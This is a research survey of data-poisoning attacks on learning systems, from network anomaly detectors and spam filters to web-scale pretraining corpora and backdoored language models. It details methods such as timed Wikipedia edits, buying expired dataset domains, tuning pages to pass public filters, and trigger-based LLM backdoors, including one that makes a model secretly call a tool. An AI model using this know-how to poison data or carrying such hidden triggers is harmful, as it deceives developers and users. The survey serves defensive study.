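Rubinstein and colleagues tested attackers with different amounts of information. A locally informed attacker sees only the traffic on the link where the chaff enters the network, and adds chaff when that link is busier than usual. Huang and colleagues report that such an attacker, by raising average traffic by 10% during a single week of training, increased the share of floods the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. An attacker with complete knowledge of the network, including its future traffic, reached 38% with the same amount of chaff. Rubinstein and colleagues included this attacker only to find the limits of the method, since nobody could know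 this much in practice.

A sudden 10% rise might attract attention, so they also designed a slower attack, called boiling frog poisoning after the folk tale that a frog won't notice water heating up slowly. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it flagged as anomalous. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The detector has already adjusted to last week's chaff, so it lets most of this week's into the next training set.

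Huang and colleagues report four schedules, in which the attacker increased the chaff by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Ten increases raise the chaff by about 10% on the slowest schedule and roughly quadruple it on the fastest. The two faster schedules made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. In an early version of the experiment, three weeks of 5% growth gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

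The weekly cleaning makes poisoning depend on evasion. Chaff can influence next week's detector only if it gets past this week's. Cleaning the data with the current model doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker has already shifted that model.

These boiling frog results come from simulated traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real data from Abilene, but it changed so much that the PCA detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attack. They argue that steady simulated traffic should be an easy case for the detector, so failing there is a serious flaw. That is fair, but the success rates may not carry over to a real network. Drift in real traffic could hide the chaff, since the detector can't distinguish ordinary change from poisoning, or it could cancel the poisoning's effect.

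Their defence greatly reduced the effect of the chaff by replacing the variance in PCA with a measure based on medians, which a minority of extreme values can't easily move. Some other detectors seem to resist slow poisoning without such a change. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied neural networks that learn the normal behaviour of industrial equipment and retrain while in use. Their poisoning could hide only certain kinds and sizes of attack, and it hid none of the ten relevant attacks in a dataset from a water treatment test plant.

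Users can also affect what a system learns. As Huang and colleagues point out, a SpamBayes user who finds spam in the inbox may train the filter on it, but few users notice good mail that has gone to the spam folder. The filter's mistakes therefore influence which messages it learns from next. In other systems, software watches for drift to tell the operator when a model is out of date, and an attacker can target that software too. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines both kinds of attack on such software.

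### One distribution for training and testing

In the causative and exploratory games, training data comes from one distribution, $P_T$, and test data from another, $P_E$. The 2010 article by Barreno and colleagues also describes a repeated game in which a single distribution, $P$, supplies both, and presents this game as a defence against causative attacks.

The defender has several classifiers, called experts (for example, ten spam filters with different designs). In each round, the defender assigns a weight to each expert, and the attacker chooses the distribution that the next message comes from. Each expert classifies the message, and the defender combines their outputs into one decision. The defender then learns the true label and adjusts the weights, so each message is test data for the current combination and training data for the next.

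The attacker may control every message, so the defender can't hope to guarantee a low error rate. The defender instead tries to keep the regret low, which is the total cost of the combined verdicts minus the total cost of the best single expert, chosen with hindsight. One standard method picks an expert at random each round and makes experts less likely to be picked as their errors mount. With $M$ experts and $K$ rounds, and a cost of 1 for each error, its expected regret is at most

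$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln M}{2}}$$

For ten filters and 10,000 messages, this is about 107 errors. If the best of the ten filters makes 200 errors, the combination should make no more than about 307, even though the defender didn't know in advance which filter was best.

This guarantee holds even if the attacker writes all the data, which is far beyond Kearns and Li's limit. The two results don't conflict, because Kearns and Li's learner has to be accurate on genuine examples, while the combined filter only has to do nearly as well as the best expert. If the attacker finds a spam message that all ten filters miss, the defender can let it through every time with no regret. Barreno and colleagues suggest that the defender respond by adding an expert designed to catch it. The method also needs correct labels after each round, which a network detector like the one on Abilene doesn't get.

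### Attackers who can watch the model change

Unlike the attacker in the one-shot causative game, an online attacker can see how the model responded to the last poisoned example before choosing the next one.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied learners that adjust their parameters slightly after every example. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the size of the step, the update is

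$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t)$$

The attacker can alter a limited number of examples in the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two goals. In their semi-online setting, the attacker cares only about the final model, as when a company trains on a stream of data and then releases the result. In the fully online setting, the model is in use throughout, so the attacker also wants it to perform badly while it is still learning.

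The order of the examples matters in both settings, unlike in SpamBayes, where the word counts come out the same in any order. Later examples can undo the effect of an early one, so an attacker with a fully online goal may have to keep adding altered examples. In teach-and-reinforce, one of Wang and Chaudhuri's strategies, the attacker misleads the model with a first batch of altered examples and spaces out the rest to keep it misled.

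Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance, which is a lot to assume. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2020) drops that assumption. Its attacker sees each example as it arrives, may alter it before the learner gets it, and has to estimate what will come later. The paper treats this as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the model's parameters by altering examples, while genuine data still to come will also move them in ways the attacker can't fully predict. The attacker tries to minimise the running total of two penalties, one for altering examples too conspicuously and one for leaving the model far from where the attacker wants it.

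Zhang and colleagues found attacks by planning a few steps ahead and replanning after each example, and by reinforcement learning. In their experiments, these attacks did nearly as well as those of an attacker who knew the future data. So an attacker's ignorance of future data gives the learner little protection. But their attacker knows the learner's update rule and can intercept every example, while someone who can only send mail or web requests has much less control.

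### What did Tay learn?

The best-known case of a system supposedly corrupted by its users is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users got it to post racist and otherwise abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning".

Whether it was poisoning depends on what Tay did with the messages it received, which Microsoft has never explained in detail. Some of the worst posts were copies of messages that users had told Tay to repeat. A program with fixed parameters could do the same. These users influenced what Tay posted without affecting its training, so this part of the attack wasn't causative under the 2010 definitions.

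Other posts are harder to explain. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied with a remark about Hitler, apparently without being told to repeat anything. Tay might have learned this from other users that day, or before the launch, from similar remarks in the public data Microsoft used to build it.

Microsoft advertised Tay as a bot that got smarter the more people chatted with it. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but didn't say what the vulnerability was. Tay may have updated its parameters, stored phrases for later use, or just kept track of each conversation. The public evidence clearly establishes only that Tay repeated what users said to it, so it is a weak example of online poisoning, though people often cite it as one.

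### Models that adjust themselves while answering

Some newer systems change their parameters at test time. An image classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly in fog. In test-time adaptation, the classifier adjusts itself to the unlabeled images it is receiving. A common method is to recompute the averages the network uses to rescale its internal features, using only the current batch of test images.

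Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that adapting to each test batch lets one person's images change how another person's are classified. Suppose a simplified classifier subtracts the batch average of some feature from each image's score and labels the image "dog" if the result is positive. A genuine image scores 12 and the batch average is 10, so the result is 2 and the label is "dog". An attacker then replaces two of the 20 images in the batch with images that score 40, while the other 18 still average 10. The average rises to 13, so the genuine image's result falls to $-1$ and it is no longer labeled "dog", even though the attacker changed neither that image nor the original training data.

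Wu and colleagues attacked six adaptation methods in this way. Ordinary evasion can't produce such errors, because a fixed model classifies each input separately. The researchers also tried defences, including mixing the batch's averages with those from the original training. In the example, an equal mix of 10 and 13 gives 11.5, and the classifier again labels the genuine image a dog. But mixing also makes the classifier adapt less to real fog.

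If the classifier only recomputes averages for each batch, the attack affects only that batch. Other adaptation methods also take a small training step on each batch and carry the new parameters forward, so an attack can harm people who send images later. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on such methods in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*. In one case, ten poisoned images lowered a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The attack is causative under the Berkeley definition even though it happens at test time, and the term "test-time poisoning" is a contradiction only if poisoning is limited to training time.

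Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, gave a model visual puzzles, each with a few solved examples. For each puzzle, they generated variations of the examples, fine-tuned a separate small set of added parameters on them, and then asked for the answer. On one set of puzzles, this raised accuracy to as much as six times that of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Because each puzzle has its own added parameters, a misleading example in one doesn't affect the next.

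*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses test-time training to help a model handle long texts. As the model reads, it trains on the text by predicting each next token, and so stores some of what it reads in its weights. If a user asks the model to read a web page or report that a stranger wrote, the stranger has supplied training data. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that trains on its own scored attempts at a single hard problem, so an attacker would have to tamper with the problem or the scoring.

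How far the damage spreads depends mostly on how long the changes to the weights last and who shares them. If a service discards the new weights after each conversation, a hostile document can mislead only the user who opened it, much as it could in the prompt of a model with fixed weights. If the service keeps the weights and uses them for everyone, the document's author can alter the answers that other people get, just as the sender of the 600-byte requests altered the detector for all later traffic. An operator can limit this by giving each user a separate copy of the changed weights, or by regularly restoring a version of the model saved before the update. Many companies instead collect users' conversations and fine-tune on them later, which leaves time to inspect the data first.

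## How can a published web page end up in a language model's training data?

An online learner can train on a web request as soon as it arrives. Pretraining a language model is much slower, and a web page has to get through crawling, text extraction, filtering, removal of duplicates and sampling before a model trains on it. Most pages don't get through all of these steps.

First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has to fetch the page. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, or block them outright. A crawler may also miss part of what a visitor sees. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running its scripts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that this keeps out automatically placed adverts, because scripts load them later.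 Readers' comments are usually part of the page itself, so the crawler saves them.

Extraction software then strips out menus and other clutter. Rule-based filters discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a language filter discards those in unwanted languages. Other programs remove duplicates and score the remaining pages for quality. In the pipeline described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model of that name, the rule-based and language filters cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion.

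Finally, the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use. Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens combines web pages with academic PDFs, code and other material. Even a page in the mix may not be used in pretraining. The larger Olmo 3 model stopped after 5.5 trillion tokens, so about 7% of the mix went unused at that stage.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for an attacker who uses software to post comments on other people's websites. They didn't post anything on real sites. They took pages that Common Crawl had saved in late 2025, replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers, and ran the pages through the public filters behind Olmo 3's data. For every million crawled pages, their rates work out as follows:

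| Condition | Share that meets it | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall chance that a planted comment reaches the corpus is about 0.13%, mostly because many pages don't accept comments. An attacker can skip those pages, and a comment on a page that does accept them has about a 4% chance. Other researchers found that 250 planted documents were enough for a simple backdoor, and getting that many into the corpus would take about 6,300 comments.

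The real number is probably higher, because a saved page doesn't show whether the site blocks automated posts. Still, the filters offer little protection against planted comments, because they evaluate each page as a whole and a good article can help the comment below it get through. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often than pages with planted ones, at 7.2% against 5.5%.

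### Buying a dataset's old addresses

The commenter has to guess which pages will end up in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to avoid most of this guessing.

One way is through image datasets that researchers share as lists of web addresses and captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright often keep a maintainer from distributing the pictures, so users download them from the listed addresses. Some of the domains later expire, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new pictures with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different data.

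They checked ten datasets and found that $60 a year or less would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. For LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, that is roughly 40,000. With $1,000, an attacker could control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release in August 2022. It had taken nearly a year to collect, and $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

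This attacker controls the picture but not the caption, much as an outsider can write spam but can't choose its label. To test whether controlling the picture was enough, Carlini and colleagues poisoned their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten kinds of object, such as apples, they picked 1,000 images whose captions mentioned it, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. A model trained on the poisoned data classified that picture as the chosen object in 60% of cases.

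The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

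### Editing just before the snapshot

The other route is Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site. Instead, it publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, twice a month for the English edition. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a bad edit is live when the snapshot software copies the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently.

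An attacker can predict that moment. The software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, and Wikipedia announces when each snapshot starts. If $t_0$ is the start of the new snapshot, $t_0'$ the start of the previous one and $t_i'$ the time at which the previous one reached article $i$, then the new one will reach it at about

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_i' - t_0')$$

If the software reached an article nine hours into the last snapshot, it will reach it again about nine hours into the next. Most predictions made this way were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

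The attacker wants to edit an article just before the software copies it, so that nobody has time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues worked out the best timing from past edits, without making any themselves. They estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. Across the 35 other language editions they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than the English one.

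The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit to a single article succeeds. An attacker couldn't poison 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice, because its administrators would block anyone who made that many bad edits. But an attacker can try again at the next snapshot.

### What the maintainers changed

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing each image's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The downloading software then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool.

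The hash check is optional, and many images fail it. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. Websites had resized, re-encoded or otherwise changed the rest. Someone who insists on matching hashes therefore loses most of the dataset to protect against an attack that nobody is known to have used. Three more datasets came out after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings, and none included hashes.

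For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to add trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

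Neither remedy works for Common Crawl. It has no trusted original to compare a page with, and no editors who check what it saves.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people openly publish poisoned data to resist AI companies. Artists can do this with Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe in *Nightshade* how it alters a picture, much as Fowl and colleagues did, so that a dog still looks like a dog to a person but has the features of, say, a cat to an image-generating model.

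Image generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small share show any one thing. In one popular dataset of 600 million, about 0.04% of the captions contain the word "fantasy". So an attacker who wants to corrupt what a model learns about one word has to outweigh only the pictures that go with that word. Ordinary pictures also vary enough to partly cancel out each other's influence, while pictures altered with Nightshade all push the model in the same direction. In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, 50 altered pictures were usually enough to make it draw cows when asked for cars. Attacks on 250 prompts left it unable to produce meaningful images of anything.

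Shan and colleagues want Nightshade to deter companies that ignore artists' requests not to use their work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, note that people downloaded it 250,000 times in the five days after its release. They also cite later research in which such protections weakened when trainers adapted to them or enlarged the images. Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on models they had poisoned themselves. The download count shows many artists were interested, but not how many altered pictures any company has trained on.

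Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, targets language models. Its organisers are anonymous. Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) reports that a source told *The Register* the organisers work for major US AI companies. On the project's website, they call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* traces the idea to a 2025 paper from Anthropic on how few documents an attacker needs to poison a model. One developer does much of the project's visible work. Zhang and colleagues found that this person wrote 54% of the posts in its Reddit forum.

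Some participating website owners set up their servers to forward crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, which generates new text or code for each request. Others add hidden links to it. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, adds these links automatically and disallows them in robots.txt, so crawlers that respect the file don't collect the poison.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026, checked 322 by hand, and found errors in 68% of those. Some of the code called functions that don't exist or had reversed logic, and one news story was about a made-up baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros.

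Very little of this material has turned up in public archives. In its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl saved 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address. Zhang and colleagues found one independent site that served the poison, and Common Crawl had no record of it. AI companies' crawlers may have collected much more, but the companies don't publish what they collect. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so its effect is unknown.

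One page has been traced from the web into a training corpus. It came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Common Crawl saved 36 pages of the maze in two of its 2025 crawls. One of those pages, which contained nonsense about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", reached FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from those crawls. FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

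Propaganda can enter the archive the same way. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted about 40,000 English-language items from the Russian Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

### How much do filters stop?

Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the filters of three public text datasets and measured how much of each kind of text got through:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
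|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

These filters remove a great deal, but they don't separate true text from false. Most Poison Fountain text is written like technical documentation, and the rule that removed most of it, which requires most words to contain a letter, removed even more of the genuine documentation. (The unfiltered pages did poorly partly because only 28% of them were in English.)

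Small changes in format can matter more than content. Zhang and colleagues generated meaningless text in the page format of a blogger's home-made crawler trap, and 92% of it passed FineWeb's filters. When they removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, only 16% passed. An attacker can download the public filters and adjust a page's format to pass them before publishing it.

*FLUX* (2026) says the existing pipelines for Common Crawl are largely alike in design, which should help an attacker who wants to get past several of them. But the table shows that their results can differ a lot. Nobody outside the large AI companies knows how well those companies' private filters would work, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues tested one.

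Filters for computer code did no better. Poison Fountain's code passed the filters of StarCoder2, an open code model, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. But StarCoder2's training data comes from code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one, which a tool called Slopinator already does.

Removing duplicates works well against anyone who posts the same text many times. Common Crawl saved 179 pages from the blogger's trap, but only 55 were distinct. Removing duplicates does nothing against Poison Fountain, whose 14 saved documents were all distinct.

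Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison, such as text meant to make a model produce gibberish. But about two thirds of false claims in ordinary prose survived, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning of the original. Rewriting therefore protects better against hidden triggers than against misinformation.

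Fewer published pages would reach training data if licensed data replaced the open web, but OpenAI, for example, uses private datasets in addition to crawled pages. Meanwhile, more than a million customers of the web company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025, according to a count cited by Zhang and colleagues. This blocking could help attackers, because if well-run sites shut crawlers out and poisoned ones stay open, the poisoned ones make up a larger share of what remains.

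Later training can weaken the effect of planted text that gets into the training data. Graf and colleagues pretrained small language models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from planted text that favoured one company over a rival. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the planted text raised the preference for that company by 19 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples reduced this to under 3 points, but in their smallest model about 40% of the effect remained.

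By 2026, developers had made a published page less likely to enter the training data, and its inclusion harder to predict, mainly by discarding most of the web. This helps against an attacker with a handful of pages, but much less against one who can publish thousands and test them on public filters first.

### No contact with the victim

All of these attacks are causative, like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. An outsider who wants to poison a spam filter has to send mail to the people who train it, but someone who poisons a web page doesn't need to contact the victim or even know who the victim will be. Many developers draw on the same archives, so one page can reach several models, including some that nobody has planned yet.

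The attacker also gets little feedback. A spammer with an account behind the filter can see which messages arrive. Someone who publishes a poisoned page can look it up in Common Crawl's index or search an open corpus such as FineWeb, but AI companies don't reveal which pages they kept. The attacker can question a released model, but if the planted behaviour doesn't appear, the page may have been dropped at any stage, or the model may have trained on it without much effect. Unlike the attacker in the one-shot causative game, this attacker can't be sure that the poison will be in the training set.

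It can also take months for an attacker to find out whether a planted page has affected a model. Nelson and colleagues' spam filter was retrained every week, but a web page can affect a language model through its training data only after a crawler collects the page, someone builds a corpus that includes it, and a developer trains and releases the model. If a chatbot repeats a page's false claims much sooner, it probably got them some other way. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who made up a ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put it on a personal website. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, that is too fast for pretraining, so the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up.

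The delay is also a problem for the developer. The operator of a spam filter can delete a bad batch of mail and retrain, but a developer who discovers poisoned pages after pretraining may have to train the model again from scratch to be sure of removing their influence.

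## How many planted documents does it take to change a language model?

Until 2025, researchers usually described attacks on pretraining by the percentage of the training data that the attacker poisoned. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the corpus and tested whether the effects lasted after the developer turned the model into a chatbot.

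They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, so the attacker wrote about 100 million tokens. The planted documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. An outsider wouldn't know how the finished chatbot marks the turns of a conversation, so the documents copied the formats of five other models. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on clean data, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They tried four attacks:

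| Attack | What the attacker wants | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish when the trigger appears | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | The model repeats its prompt when the trigger appears | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Belief manipulation | A preference for one product, or a factual error, with no trigger | Consistent bias towards the planted answer |
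| Jailbreaking | Compliance with harmful requests when the trigger appears | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

Some effect of the jailbreak survived fine-tuning, since the trigger still made many answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the usual data, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern.

They tried lower rates only for denial of service, their strongest attack. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly worked at 0.001%, which was a million tokens.

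Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of a corpus, partly because they read Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% figure for Wikipedia as the share an attacker could poison, rather than the chance that a single edit succeeds. A fixed percentage also becomes harder to reach as corpora grow. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion.

### The same 250 documents at every size

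*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to plant a fixed share of the training data. It used the denial-of-service attack again. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. A model that trains on enough of these documents learns that nonsense follows the trigger.

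The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient ratio, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

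They measured success by perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens to which a model gives the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is usually defined as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means the tokens were about as hard to predict as random picks from 100 equally likely options. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably broken.

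The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but worked at every size with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The curves for 250 documents in Anthropic's summary of the study show a rise of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the rise ended between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

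The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The contamination rates for the smallest and largest models were therefore

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} = 0.00016\%$$

If the planted share of the training data had decided the outcome, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as the smallest. An attacker using Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.1% would have written about 155,000.

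This result doesn't contradict Kearns and Li's bound, which concerns the overall error rate. A backdoor hardly affects that rate, because genuine text almost never contains the trigger. But the result does undermine a common inference from percentages, that a corpus ten times larger is ten times harder to poison. A larger corpus includes more pages that an attacker could write, while the attacker still needs about the same number.

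Graf and colleagues' experiments on planted brand preferences allow a rough check with a different kind of poison. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. A model with 150 million parameters and a contamination rate of 0.01% therefore trained on about 600,000 planted tokens, and its preference shifted by 16.0 percentage points before fine-tuning. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and a rate of 0.001% trained on about 520,000, and its preference shifted by 11.2 points. The share of planted tokens was one-tenth as large, but the effect was only 30% smaller. Dilution may have weakened the attack somewhat, although the models also differed in size.

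Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation from a much simpler model, a single artificial neuron. They ask how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it must move an input, when the attacker controls a share $\pi$ of one class of training examples. If the neuron can only weigh fixed features, the required strength $\alpha$ grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If it can also learn a new feature that detects the trigger, $\alpha$ grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so dividing the share by 100 requires a trigger about 3 times stronger rather than 10. This helps explain why tiny shares can work, but it doesn't explain why the number of planted documents needed would stay constant, because a trigger of fixed strength would eventually fail as the share fell.

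### What the number depends on

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement of the planted text matters. Full pretraining runs would have cost too much, so they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved checkpoints. In these runs, a trigger of three Latin-sounding words made the model switch from English to German.

Pythia updates its parameters after each batch of 1,024 passages. The researchers poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and planted text in 10%, 25% or 50% of the passages in a poisoned batch. Success again depended mainly on the total number of planted passages used in training. When each poisoned batch contained more planted passages, the attack required a larger total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on planted text. A real attacker's pages would usually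 be spread thinly across batches, so fewer would be needed.

To test whether timing matters, the researchers trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of planted passages, starting after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. With the size of the updates held equal, the attack worked after about four such batches at each point, however much clean text the model had already been trained on. Four batches contain about 4,000 passages, far more than 250, so the figure of 250 applies only to one behaviour and one way of spreading the documents.

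The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. They fitted a formula to the success rate $S$ with $N$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

$$S = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{N}}$$

By this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well. They got a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Making it switch to German in more than 80% of cases took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

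The number of poisoned examples needed varies much more when the training procedure changes. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number from 20 to 90. The order of the examples mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The Llama attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the training data. It mostly failed when they all came first, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

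### When clean data helps the attacker

In the Llama experiments, the added clean data was ordinary instructions. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instead added clean examples that closely resembled the poisoned ones, and found that these could strengthen a backdoor.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request began with the name Michael, and each answer was a bird name that had gone out of use since the 19th century. The model then answered general questions from "Michael" in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from James or Alice to the training data, answered with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. The rate for other names stayed low.

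Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version, a request for a bird has weight $a$ and the name Michael has weight $b$, and the weights of the clues present in a prompt add up to determine how old-fashioned the answer is. Every poisoned example contains both clues, so any weights with $a + b = 1$ fit. With these examples alone, training tends to put the weight on the bird request, which has no effect on questions about other things. The clean examples ask for a bird without mentioning Michael and have modern answers, so adding them requires $a = 0$. That leaves $b = 1$, and the name alone triggers the behaviour.

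The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar run on another model, 100 old bird names among many modern ones produced a rate of only 7.7%. But a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could find it harmless, then create a backdoor by mixing it with good data.

### From gibberish to actions

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the 250-document result doesn't show that an attacker could make a frontier model do something like steal data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In the public summary of training content that EU law requires, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-5.5, at least 38 times as much as the largest model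 in the study had.

Later fine-tuning experiments suggest that harder behaviours need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to make a 4-billion-parameter model secretly call a software tool when its input contains a trigger. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model tended to call the tool without the trigger too, which would expose the attack.

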